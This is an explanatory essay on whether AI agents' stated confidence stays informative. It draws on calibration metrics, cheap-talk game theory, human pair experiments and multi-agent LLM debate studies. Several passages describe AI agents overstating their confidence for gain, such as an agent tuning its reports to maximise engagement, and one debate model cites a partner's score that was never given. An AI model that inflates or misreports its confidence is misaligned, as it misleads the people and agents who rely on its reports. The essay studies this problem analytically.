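# Whether expressed confidence stays informative among strategic AI agents in debate and negotiation

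## What stated confidence conveys and how to measure it

AI agents built on large language models often work together, passing answers to one another with a stated degree of confidence. Suppose two such agents are looking for the cause of a payment system failure. One has read the server logs and tells its partner it is 90% sure that a database update caused the failure. The partner suspects a network fault, cannot see the logs, and has to settle on one explanation before the repair starts. How much the partner should trust the 90% depends on facts that are not in the message: how often the speaker is right when it gives that figure, whether it gives the same figure for everything, and whether it gains anything if its explanation prevails. The last point hardly matters when both agents only want the system to work again, but it matters a great deal in a negotiation, or in a debate where a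 judge (a person or model) decides who wins. When does stated confidence still inform the listener if the speaker can gain from being believed?

*The Confidence Game* (2026) poses the same problem for an AI agent and a human user. For each request, the agent reports its confidence, and the user decides whether to delegate the task or do it herself. The agent chooses its reports to maximise engagement or revenue.

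Stated confidence is the number or words an agent uses to tell others how sure it is of a claim. Private confidence is the agent's own estimate of how likely the claim is to be right, as far as anyone can elicit or infer it with nothing at stake. An agent is overconfident if its private confidence exceeds its accuracy, and it overstates if its stated confidence exceeds its private confidence. An agent can do either without the other. For example, an agent that is privately 70% confident, states 90% and is right 90% of the time overstates its confidence, even though the stated figure matches its accuracy.

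A language model generates a statement of confidence, whether a number such as "90%" or a hedge such as "probably", the same way it generates other text, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and usually after its answer. Experimenters can also measure confidence from the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens of the answer itself. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) also lists estimates based on the agreement among repeated answers to one question.

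Private confidence is harder to measure than stated confidence, and every method relies on a proxy. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) uses token probabilities as the internal signal of debating agents and notes, citing earlier work, that a verbal report may differ from the model's underlying uncertainty. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) instead samples repeatedly and treats the model as less certain the more often it contradicts its own answer. Researchers can then compare the confidence a model conveys with the confidence it appears to have. *MetaFaith* (2025) gives the example "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961", in which the date is stated with less certainty than the profession. Its score takes the gap between conveyed certainty and internal confidence for each assertion, averages the gaps and subtracts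 the result from 1. If readers took "possibly" to mean 60% while the model gave 1961 in nine samples out of ten, the date would contribute a gap of 0.3. A model can score perfectly and still be wrong most of the time because, as *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) stresses, the comparison is with the model's own confidence and not with the facts. The score therefore helps measure overstatement but not overconfidence.

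A speaker is calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right, so that 80% of the claims they make with 80% confidence are right. Stated confidence is informative to the extent that it separates right claims from wrong ones, whether or not the numbers are calibrated. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, call a weather forecaster well calibrated if listeners can accept the predictions "at face value". They add that a forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day meets this standard but is useless to anyone who already knows that frequency.

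### Four speakers with the same knowledge

Suppose four speakers answer the same set of questions, half of them easy and half hard. Each speaker gets 90% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones right, or 70% overall. They differ only in the confidence they state. Speaker A states 90% on easy questions and 50% on hard ones. B always states 70%. C states 99% on easy questions and 80% on hard ones. D always states 95%.

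The usual overall measure of such statements is the Brier score, the average of (f − y)², where f is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. A's expected score is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09 on an easy question and 0.25 on a hard one, for a mean of 0.17. The same calculation gives 0.21 for B, 0.219 for C and 0.2725 for D.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. The first two terms require grouping the answers by the number the speaker stated. Reliability is the squared difference between the stated number and its group's accuracy, averaged over all answers, so zero is the best value despite the name. Resolution is the squared difference between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, averaged in the same way. Uncertainty, which depends only on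 the questions and answers, is the overall accuracy times one minus that accuracy, here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

| Speaker | Says on easy / hard | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Brier score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% / 50% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| B | 70% / 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| C | 99% / 80% | 0.049 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.219 | 0.17 |
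| D | 95% / 95% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.2725 | 0.21 |

C scores worse than B, even though B's statements carry no information. That ranking is fair for a naive listener, who takes reports at face value. A sophisticated listener, who knows C's habit and corrects for it, reads "99%" as 90% and "80%" as 50%. This correction, called recalibration, replaces a stated number with the past accuracy of such statements, and it makes C exactly as informative as A. But D gives the same number for easy and hard questions, so the listener can only read "95%" as 70%, which makes D as uninformative as B.

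The tie between A and C holds under every proper scoring rule, not only the Brier score. A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster the highest average reward for reporting its true probability. DeGroot and Fienberg prove that every such score splits into a calibration part and a part that depends only on how often each statement occurs and how often it comes true. A and C have the same frequencies, so they tie on the second part. DeGroot and Fienberg also describe an ordering that needs no score. One forecaster is "sufficient" for another if somebody who hears only the first could generate reports with the second's statistical pattern, using dice if necessary but no knowledge of the outcomes. A and C are sufficient for each other, because swapping labels turns either one's reports into the other's. Both are sufficient for B, because a listener can produce B's reports while ignoring what A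 or C says, but nobody can recover A's reports from B's.

*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) uses a stricter standard, counting a forecast as useful only if its resolution exceeds its reliability, which means it scores better than always stating the base rate. C narrowly fails this test. The test is right for a listener that must act on the numbers as stated, such as a program with a fixed threshold, but it undervalues C for a listener with a record of C's past answers.

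Such a record can be short when the exaggeration is large. Of twenty answers that C gives with 80% confidence, ten are right on average, rather than the sixteen expected at face value. But an agent that meets a stranger has no record, and even a long record is of limited use if the listener cannot tell which speaker a number comes from. Suppose that half of all messages come from A and half from a speaker that says 99% on easy questions and 90% on hard ones. Each speaker has a resolution of 0.04 on its own. If the listener cannot tell them apart, their combined "90%" answers are right 70% of the time, which is the base rate, and resolution drops to 0.02.

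The record also doesn't show why C's numbers are too high. C may privately believe 90% and 50% and exaggerate, or it may sincerely believe the 99% and 80% it states and be overconfident. The listener makes the same correction in both cases, but the difference matters when someone tries to improve C's reports by changing what C gains from them.

### Measures of informativeness

Many experiments on language models report expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, the experimenter sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its bin. A and B both score 0, C scores 0.195 and D scores 0.25. B scores 0 because its confidence is constant and equal to its overall accuracy. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026)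 points out that this always yields zero ECE, even though right and wrong answers receive identical numbers. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, accordingly treat ECE as a measure of reliability only. A low ECE is therefore not evidence that a listener can learn anything from the reports, so informativeness must be measured separately.

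One of them is resolution, which *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) describes as the part of the uncertainty about the outcome that the forecasts explain. For A and C, this is 0.04 out of 0.21, or 19%. Resolution depends only on the accuracy behind each statement, so relabelling the statements doesn't change it, even if the labels are reversed. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case of a classifier that always predicts the opposite of the truth and has the highest possible resolution. A listener can use such a source perfectly well if they know about the inversion, but will be badly misled if they don't.

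A simpler measure is the gap between mean confidence on right answers and mean confidence on wrong ones. A averages 75.7% when right and 56.7% when wrong, a gap of 19 points. C averages 92.2% and 83.2%, a gap of 9 points. The gap shrinks when a speaker reports all its confidence levels near the top of the scale, even if a listener who recalibrates them loses no information. The gap is also related to the Brier score through a decomposition by the psychologist Frank Yates. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (Hebling Vieira, 2026) sets out this decomposition, in which the score equals the variance of the forecasts, plus the variance of the outcomes, minus twice their covariance, plus the squared difference between their means. The covariance is the gap multiplied by the uncertainty term, so for C it is 0.0905 × 0.21 = 0.019.

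AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 0.5 for random ranking. Ties count as half. In the example, a random right answer comes from an easy question with probability 0.643, and a random wrong answer comes from a hard one with probability 0.833. The right answer therefore has higher confidence 53.6% of the time and the two tie 40.5% of the time, so AUROC is 0.738 for both A and C. Recalibration that preserves the order of the confidence values leaves AUROC unchanged. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses this property to distinguish a badly scaled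 report from a weak one.

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much a statement reduces the listener's uncertainty about whether the answer is right. Before A or C says anything, the answer has a 70% chance of being right, which leaves 0.881 bits of uncertainty. Afterwards, the listener faces a 90% chance (0.469 bits) half the time and a 50% chance (1 bit) the other half. The average is 0.734 bits, so the statement conveys 0.147 bits. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends Murphy's three terms to every proper score, and for the logarithmic score the resolution term is the mutual information.

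Two more speakers, both right 70% of the time, show where these measures differ. The first is A with its labels reversed, so it says 50% on easy questions and 90% on hard ones. The second, E, recognises one in ten of its answers as certainly wrong, gives those answers 0%, and gives all the rest 78%.

| Speaker | Resolution | Gap in mean confidence | AUROC | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
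| A | 0.040 | 0.19 | 0.738 | 0.147 |
| C | 0.040 | 0.09 | 0.738 | 0.147 |
| B and D | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A reversed | 0.040 | −0.19 | 0.262 | 0.147 |
| E | 0.054 | 0.26 | 0.667 | 0.194 |

E does better than A on every measure except AUROC, where A does better. Neither is sufficient for the other, so no calculation can settle which is more informative in general. DeGroot and Fienberg note that their ordering leaves many pairs of forecasters unranked. A listener who wants to weed out hopeless answers should prefer E, while one deciding which answers to double-check may well prefer A. So a claim that confidence became "less informative" in an experiment is a claim about a particular measure.

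### Equilibrium, cheap talk, pooling and babbling

All these speakers follow fixed habits, whereas game theory deals with speakers and listeners who choose their strategies. A game is any situation in which each party's result depends partly on what the others do. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no party gains by changing its own strategy alone, and in which the parties' beliefs fit those strategies. For example, if the listener takes "90%" to mean an easy question, speakers must in fact say "90%" on easy questions.

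Statements of confidence are mostly cheap talk, meaning messages that carry no direct penalty, bind nobody and cannot be verified. A model can write 99% as easily as 80%, and one wrong answer does not refute an "80%". Cheap talk can still convey information. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a firm filling a demanding job and an undemanding one, with an applicant who knows her own ability. If she would be miserable in a job that didn't match her ability, she tells the truth and the firm believes her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way, so the claim carries no information.

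The words are arbitrary. Farrell and Rabin observe that the applicant could equally say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, if the firm understands the code. C's inflated scale and A's reversed labels are codes of this kind.

In pooling, speakers in different situations send the same message, so the listener cannot tell them apart. D pools easy and hard questions by stating 95% confidence on both. Varied numbers can also be uninformative. Sobel (2007) points out in *Signaling Games* that speakers of every type may pick at random from the same set of signals, in which case the listener learns nothing. Babbling is an equilibrium in which messages carry no information and listeners ignore them. It exists in every cheap-talk game, because a speaker has no reason to choose words carefully if the listener ignores them, and the listener has no reason to pay attention to words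 chosen carelessly. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides *Cheap Talk* add that in some games every equilibrium is uninformative, for instance when the speaker wants the same action from the listener whatever the truth is. Farrell and Rabin consider babbling absurd when interests coincide and the parties share a language, because people start from the usual meaning of words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

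In the four-speaker example, a conflict of interest can make stated confidence less informative. Suppose the speaker earns a fee whenever the listener adopts its answer, and the listener adopts answers given at "90%" but not at "50%". A's habit is then not an equilibrium, because A gains by saying 90% on hard questions too. The same is true of C's habit once the listener has learned to adopt answers at "99%" but not at "80%". C's inflation alone lost no information. Information is lost when a speaker also uses its top number for hard questions, and the loss grows as it does so more often. If A says 90% on every easy question and half of the hard ones, its "90%" answers are right 77% of the time and resolution falls from 0.04 to 0.013. If A says 90% on every question, resolution is zero and the listener does best to ignore the number.

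## When to defer to a partner's stated confidence

Suppose a payment system needs repair because of either a network fault or a database update, and two agents both want only the right repair. The listener, which cannot see the system's logs, is 60% sure the cause is the network fault, while its partner states 90% confidence that it is the database update. The listener defers if it adopts its partner's answer because of the stated 90%. Whether it should defer depends on how often it is right when it is 60% sure and how often its partner is right when it says 90%.

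### The rule for two answers

Suppose a listener is 60% sure of its answer to each of 100 questions, and its partner states 90% confidence in each of its own. We assume for now that both figures are accurate and that the agents' errors are independent. Both agents are then right on 54 questions and both are wrong on 4. Only the listener is right on 6, and only the partner is right on 36. They disagree on 42 questions, and the partner is right on 36 of those, or 86%, so the listener should defer.

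Odds give the same result faster. The odds for an answer are its probability divided by the probability that it is wrong, so the partner's 90% means 9 to 1 for the database update. The listener's 60% for a network fault means 1.5 to 1 against the update. If both causes were equally likely before anyone looked, and the two agents' evidence is independent, Bayes' rule lets the listener multiply: 9 × 1/1.5 = 6, which is a probability of 86%. More generally, let p be the listener's confidence in its own answer, and q the accuracy of the claims that the partner states at this level. The odds for the partner's answer are

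q/(1 − q) × (1 − p)/p

and they exceed 1 exactly when q exceeds p. The number the partner states appears nowhere in the formula. It only tells the listener which q to look up.

| Accuracy of the partner's "90%" claims | Odds for the partner's answer | Probability of the partner's answer | What a listener at 60% should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 86% | defer |
| 75% | 2 | 67% | defer |
| 55% | 0.81 | 45% | keep its own answer |

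A partner whose "90%" claims are right 75% of the time states numbers that are 15 points too high, but the listener should still defer. The listener cannot correct for a loss of informativeness, as speakers A, C and D show. Take a listener that is right 60% of the time on easy and hard questions alike. With A, it follows the "90%" answers and overrides the "50%" ones, which makes it right on 90% of the easy questions and 60% of the hard ones, or 75% overall. It does equally well with C if it knows that C's "80%" answers are right only half the time. A naive listener follows C on everything and gets 70%. With D, who always says 95%, even a sophisticated listener gets only 70%. It follows D every time because D is right more often than the listener is, and it would do the same if D gave no number. A listener that is right 75% of the time would ignore D, but could raise its accuracy to 82.5%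 by following A or C on the easy questions.

The listener's own confidence needs the same scrutiny as its partner's. If the listener is right only 45% of the time when it reports 60% confidence, it will keep its own answer in cases where it should defer.

### Hard cases for the premises

The odds formula assumes independent evidence, but when two agents work on the same failure, their evidence may well not be independent. Suppose both agents have seen an alert that makes the database update three times as likely as a network fault. The listener also has traffic data that favour a network fault by 4.5 to 1, so overall it favours the network fault by 1.5 to 1, or 60%. The log reader has evidence from the logs that favours the update by 4 to 3. Combined with the alert, this gives 4 to 1, so it states 80%. Multiplying the two agents' odds gives 2.67, or 73% for the update, and the listener defers.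 But this counts the alert twice. Dividing by the alert's odds of 3 gives 0.89, or 47%, so the listener should keep its own answer. If the log reader had seen only the alert, it would have stated 75%, and the listener would have had nothing to learn from it, even though it was more confident than the listener.

The same error makes agreement look stronger than it is. If three agents read the same alert and each state 80%, multiplying their odds seems to give 64 to 1, or 98%, but the evidence still supports only 80%. A base rate that two agents both know is also shared evidence, so the listener must divide their combined odds by the base-rate odds once. Suppose four in five such failures are network faults and the rest come from an update. A listener who is only 60% confident in a network fault must have seen something that favours the update, and a partner who is 90% confident in the update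 has seen far more. The probability that the update is to blame is then 96%, whereas multiplying the odds without the correction gives 86%. To make these corrections, the listener has to know what evidence its partner has looked at, which a confidence figure alone does not show.

A stranger has no record, so the listener has to estimate q from what it knows about strangers in general. Suppose half of strangers are careful speakers like A, and half are bluffers who say 90% on every question but are right 55% of the time. Careful speakers say 90% on only half of the questions, so two thirds of all "90%" messages come from bluffers, and "90%" messages overall are right 67% of the time. A listener who is 60% confident in a different answer should still defer, though the partner's answer then has only a 57% chance of being right. If fewer than a quarter of strangers were careful, the listener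 should keep its own answer.

People seem to be less wary than this rule recommends. Sah and colleagues found that when feedback on accuracy was unavailable or costly, confident advisers were persuasive whether or not they were accurate. Participants also became less interested in buying data on an adviser's past performance as the adviser's confidence rose, whereas the rule recommends checking more. A partner that says 50% will rarely change the mind of a listener at 60%, so checking its record is mostly wasted effort. A stranger's "90%" is worth checking because it should decide the listener's answer if the record is good and count for little if the record is bad. When participants could see how accurate the advisers had been, they gave confident but inaccurate ones low credibility ratings, which matters more in repeated dealings.

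A partner's record can also mislead when it comes mostly from a different kind of task. Suppose a partner made its last 100 claims with 90% confidence. Eighty concerned errors in code, where it was right 90% of the time, and 20 concerned system outages, where it was right 55% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 83%, and a listener that relies on that figure gives the partner's view of the present outage a 76% chance of being right. Using the outage claims alone lowers that to 45%, which reverses the decision. But an accuracy of 55% measured on only 20 claims has a standard error of 11 points, so the listener cannot be confident that the partner's true accuracy on outages is below 60%.

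Even a long record from the right task goes out of date if the partner learns what the listener responds to. Suppose A notices that the listener follows only its "90%" answers and starts to claim 90% on half of the hard questions too, which lowers the overall accuracy of its "90%" answers to 77%. A listener that is 80% sure of its own answer and trusts the old record will give A's conflicting answer a 69% chance of being right and defer, when the true chance is 45%. Balode, Jayles and colleagues studied two advisers competing for one client and used game theory to derive a strategy of this kind, in which an adviser tells the truth when the client favours them and lies when the client ignores them. Across seven studies with 802 participants, an adviser who used this strategy consistently outcompeted an honest one. A record gathered while the client was following such an adviser would be little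 help in judging the adviser's claims after they fell out of favour.

### Confidence sharing in pairs

Psychologists have tested how well people with shared aims combine their confidence. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) showed pairs of people two very brief displays of six striped patches. One patch in one of the displays had slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each person privately chose the display they thought contained it. If their choices differed, they talked until they agreed on a joint answer. The researchers measured each person's sensitivity, meaning how steeply their choices shifted from one display to the other as the contrast difference grew, and measured the pair's sensitivity the same way from its joint answers.

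They compared the results with four models of what partners pass to each other. In the table, s₁ and s₂ are the two people's sensitivities, and the last two columns give the pair's sensitivity as a multiple of the better member's.

| What the partners use | Pair's sensitivity | Equal partners | Weaker partner at a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only, with a coin flip to settle disputes | (s₁ + s₂)/2 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
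| Choices, plus knowledge of who is usually better | the larger of s₁ and s₂ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Confidence on each trial | (s₁ + s₂)/√2 | 1.41 | 0.88 |
| The perceived contrast and its reliability | √(s₁² + s₂²) | 1.41 | 1.03 |

The confidence formula follows from a simple model in which each person perceives the true contrast difference plus random noise with standard deviation σ. A person's sensitivity, s, is proportional to 1/σ. Each person's reading is the perceived difference divided by σ. Its sign shows which display the person favours, and confidence depends on how far it is from zero. The pair adds the two readings and goes with the sign of the sum. If the true difference is d, the readings average d/σ₁ and d/σ₂, and each has a variance of 1. Their sum averages d(1/σ₁ + 1/σ₂) and has a standard deviation of √2, so the pair performs like a single observer with sensitivity (s₁ + s₂)/√2.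 The pair outperforms its better member only if the weaker member's sensitivity is more than √2 − 1, or about 0.41, times the better member's.

If one member of a pair judges a contrast difference correctly 84% of the time, working with an equally sensitive partner raises accuracy to 92%. Working with a partner who has a quarter of the sensitivity, and is right 60% of the time alone, lowers it to 81%. The second pair would have reached 85% if they had shared what they saw and how reliable it was.

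*What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* attributes the loss to partners sharing only the ratio of perceived difference to noise. Somebody who hears only that ratio cannot tell a large difference with a lot of noise from a small one with little noise. In the example, a reading of 1.5 standard deviations is right 95% of the time from the stronger partner and 68% of the time from the weaker one. A pair that simply adds the readings gives them equal weight. If each partner knew the other's sensitivity, they could weight the readings accordingly and match the 85%. Bahrami and colleagues advise people with very different sensitivities to avoid collaboration and rely on the better one. That is sound advice unless the partners can recalibrate each other's confidence, in which case they can gain something from even a weak partner.

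The experiments matched the confidence model closely. In the first, 15 pairs of fairly similar people outperformed their better members. In the second, which had 11 pairs, the researchers secretly added visual noise on random trials for one member, both or neither. Pairs gained when both members had the same noise, but showed no reliable gain when only one had it. When the weaker member's sensitivity was less than 0.4 times the stronger member's, most pairs did worse than the stronger member alone. A track record could not have helped them, because the noise moved between partners without warning.

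Two further experiments tested talk and feedback separately. Fourteen pairs who exchanged only their choices, but learned the right answer after each trial, did no better than their better members. Eleven pairs who could talk but never learned the right answer did outperform their better members. Knowing a partner's usual accuracy therefore did not replace knowing how sure the partner was on a given trial. The samples are small, but *Group decision-making is optimal in adolescence* later found average gains of 13% and 25% over the better member in two age groups of 18 and 16 pairs. It is less certain that the pairs shared confidence, because Bahrami and colleagues inferred this from the fit of the model. They concede that people may instead have communicated contrast and reliability separately and then used them badly.

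Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues (2014), in *Does interaction matter?*, tested whether a pair could skip discussion and always take the more confident member's answer. They used data from 29 pairs of men who had rated their confidence in each private choice, and put the ratings on a common scale before applying the rule. The rule outperformed the better member when the weaker member's sensitivity was more than about 0.6 of the better member's, and did worse than the better member below that. Using a common scale slightly helped well-matched pairs but hurt unequal ones, whose differences in average confidence partly reflected real differences in skill. Rescaling everyone's confidence to the same average therefore can't replace recalibrating it against results.

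The pairs' own joint decisions were as good as the rule's when partners were well matched and better when they were unequal, including in pairs who could see each other's ratings but not talk. One likely reason is that people considered how informative each partner's confidence was. Differences in AUROC explained about 30% of the variation in whose answer prevailed.

### Equal weight for unequal partners

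This adjustment is much too small when partners differ greatly in ability. In *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures*, Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2015) had pairs of men in Denmark, Iran and China do a similar visual task. When two partners disagreed, one of them, chosen at random, decided for both. *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (Medical Xpress, 2015) gives the main figures, from 98 men and 256 trials per pair. When partners disagreed, the better one was right about 70% of the time but chose the weaker one's answer in more than 40% of cases. The weaker partner chose the better one's answer in only about half of cases, despite being right only about 30% of the time.

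Medical Xpress compares these rates with 30% and 70%, a rough yardstick because it implies that people should follow a partner exactly as often as the partner is right. If you know only the two success rates, the best policy is to follow the better partner every time, which is right in 70% of disputes. Following the better partner in a random 70% of disputes is right only 58% of the time. Taking the weaker partner's answer makes sense only when something about the case, such as unusual confidence, suggests that answer is more likely to be right. By either standard, the weaker partners kept to their own answers far too often. The bias persisted when the researchers showed both men how well each was doing, when they secretly made the task harder for the weaker one, and when they paid for correct decisions.

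Bahrami, the senior author, suggests that people may want to share responsibility for errors or avoid excluding a partner. Medical Xpress calls the bias an apparently universal human trait, but a study of men doing one visual task is weak evidence for that. *Social influence protects collective decision making from equality bias* found that the bias depends on the procedure. Pairs who first decided privately gave the less reliable partner too much credit, while in pairs who negotiated straight away, the more reliable partner dominated. Bahrami's explanations are also social, so they give little reason to expect the same bias in language models. Researchers have directly tested how these models use each other's confidence.

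### The confidence heuristic

People often know nothing about a partner's past accuracy, and then they tend to treat confidence as a sign of knowledge, which is called the confidence heuristic. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, while the other was overconfident and gave more extreme estimates. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. They took this adviser's confidence as a sign of greater knowledge and, in the third experiment, also credited the adviser with more correct calls.

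There is a case for deferring to a confident partner, even though it can look like a plain error. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) sets out a game-theoretic argument that Thomas and McFadyen made in 1995. It concerns games in which the players want the same outcome but have different information about which outcome that is. Thomas and McFadyen show that if players express confidence in proportion to how sure they are, and listeners find confident statements more persuasive, the players exchange information efficiently and reach the outcome that is best for both.

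A version of Pulford and colleagues' restaurant example shows why nobody gains by exaggerating their confidence when both partners want the same outcome. Ava and Ben each value a meal together at the better of two restaurants at 2, a meal together at the worse one at 1, and eating apart at 0. Ava is 80% sure that the Thai restaurant is better, and Ben, on independent but weaker evidence, is 55% sure that the Italian one is. Combining their odds gives a 77% chance that the Thai restaurant is better, so going there together is worth 1.77 to each of them on average, and going to the Italian one 1.23. If both follow whoever is surer, they eat Thai. Ben could get them to the Italian restaurant by claiming to be 95% sure, but that would lower his own average payoff by about half a point. If the Italian restaurant paid him a commission worth 1, however, the false claim would raise his average payoff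 to 2.23, and Ava could no longer rely on his stated confidence.

Pulford and colleagues tested the heuristic on 28 pairs of students. Both members of a pair looked at the same nine photographs, and each had a composite picture of a suspect that the other could not see. On the key trials, one composite closely resembled one of the photographs and the other resembled none of them. In a pilot study, people with a good composite picked the right face 73% of the time and were about 63% confident on average. People with a poor one picked it 7% of the time, less often than chance, and were about 37% confident. Although people with poor composites were overconfident by 30 points and people with good ones were underconfident by 10, higher confidence still went with higher accuracy.

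The main experiment confirmed that evidence made people more confident, and that this confidence made them more persuasive. The effect was much larger when geometric shapes replaced faces. In a third experiment it was about as strong over instant messages as face to face, so it does not depend on tone of voice or facial expression. The members with strong evidence also tended to suggest an answer first, which may itself have persuaded their partners. The pairs had common interests and unequal evidence by design, so the results show that the heuristic works under the conditions Thomas and McFadyen assumed, but not how common those conditions are.

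One of those conditions is that confidence rises with knowledge across speakers as well as within each one. If everyone exaggerates equally, the more confident speaker is still the better informed. But if only C exaggerates, its claim of 80% outweighs an honest partner's 60%, although C is right only half the time when it says 80%. *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence* notes that numerous studies have found that the same expression of confidence can stand for very different degrees of uncertainty in different people. Greater confidence can even accompany the wrong answer. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* describes experiments by Koriat in which pairs kept relying on confidence when it was misleading, and did worse together than alone.

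The surer partner must also know something that the other has not already taken into account, and must be unable to simply share it. Thomas and McFadyen thought the heuristic applied mainly where people cannot communicate their evidence directly, as with a resemblance between faces. Pulford and colleagues note that on questions with demonstrable answers, a good argument can win even when the person making it is not very confident. The agent that read the payment system's logs could quote the relevant lines and let its partner judge the evidence.

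The argument for deferring depends most on shared aims. Pulford and colleagues give the example of a used-car dealer who assures a customer that a car will last five more years. The dealer may well know more about the car, but the customer has little reason to be persuaded. Pulford, Mangiarulo and Colman (2025) report in *Confidence signalling aids deception in strategic interactions* that confidence can even help a deceiver when interests diverge.

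## How well cooperating AI agents use each other's confidence

Researchers have studied confidence between cooperating language models mainly through multi-agent debate, in which several models answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Despite the name, the agents share the goal of answering correctly, and nobody rewards them for winning. A conflict of interest therefore cannot explain cases where stated confidence fails to help them.

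Cooperating agents can still fail to use each other's confidence well in two ways. The speaker's reports may be uninformative, like speaker D's constant 95%, in which case the remedy is a better speaker. The listener may also give informative reports the wrong weight, as a naive listener does with speaker C's. A better listener can help with this, as can recalibrating the reports before they reach the listener.

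### One round of debate

Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, paired GPT-4o-mini with either Llama-3.1-70B or Phi-4. A debate runs as follows:

1. Each model answers alone, giving its reasons, an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100.
2. A formula fitted beforehand on separate questions recalibrates each score.
3. GPT-4o-mini reads both replies with their scores, then writes new reasons, a new answer and a new score. Its prompt tells it to pay special attention to the scores and to examine low-confidence answers further.
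4. Its partner does the same, with GPT-4o-mini's latest reply added.
5. After a second such round, the answer with the higher score becomes the joint answer.

Lin and Hooi obtained the confidence scores in two ways. In one version, the model states a number. In the other, they take the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so that long answers don't score lower just for being long. An answer of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 gets √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6, or a score of 60.

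One of their debates concerns the crops grown at Yangshao, a Neolithic culture in China. GPT-4o-mini chose beans, millet and maize, with a score of 71. Llama chose millet, cabbage and rice, with a score of 85, and pointed out that maize came from the Americas and reached Asia much later. GPT-4o-mini switched, citing both the scores and the argument, but the argument alone might have persuaded it. In the next round, GPT-4o-mini also cited a score of 92 that Llama had never given. So when agents see each other's scores and reach the right answer, that is weak evidence that the scores influenced the result.

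### Putting two models' scores on one scale

Accuracy over many questions is better evidence. Lin and Hooi tested each pair of agents on four benchmarks, and debates with recalibrated token-probability scores beat debates without scores in all eight comparisons, by 1 to 5 points. Part of this gain comes from settling final disagreements with the more confident agent's answer instead of a coin flip, which doesn't depend on communication during the debate. But the models' individual answers also improved. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, GPT-4o-mini's final accuracy rose from 0.806 to 0.833 and Phi-4's from 0.804 to 0.827.

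That pair gained nothing from raw token-probability scores. The table shows how often the more confident model was right when only one of the two was right and their scores differed.

| Scores shown (GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4, MMLU) | Surer model right, first answers | Surer model right, after one round | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.805 |
| Token probability, raw | 61% of 212 | 27% of 99 | 0.801 |
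| Token probability, recalibrated | 67% of 394 | 57% of 174 | 0.835 |
| Self-report, raw | 67% of 308 | 62% of 149 | 0.829 |
| Self-report, recalibrated | 66% of 326 | 56% of 149 | 0.834 |

With 2,000 questions, chance would rarely produce a gap as large as the one between 0.801 and 0.835, but it could easily produce the one between 0.829 and 0.834.

The recalibration formula is 1/(1 + e^−(As + B)), where s is the raw score and A and B are fitted numbers. As long as A is positive, the formula keeps the order of a model's scores, so it cannot make that model's reports more informative. It does change how the two models' scores compare, and it breaks ties, which were common among the raw scores. If both models score 100, for example, their separate formulas might give 85 for one and 80 for the other, and the pair then follows the model that is more reliable at the top of its scale. The raw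 token probabilities were therefore informative but given the wrong weight.

Comparing agents' confidence more accurately does not guarantee a better joint answer. When GPT-4o-mini debated Llama on MMLU with self-reported scores, recalibration made the correct model the more confident one in 69% of initial disagreements, up from 48%, but joint accuracy rose by at most half a percentage point. Debate also does not always beat the better model working alone. On BIGGSM, a set of hard arithmetic problems, GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 together scored 0.747 with recalibrated token probabilities, while Phi-4 alone scored 0.760.

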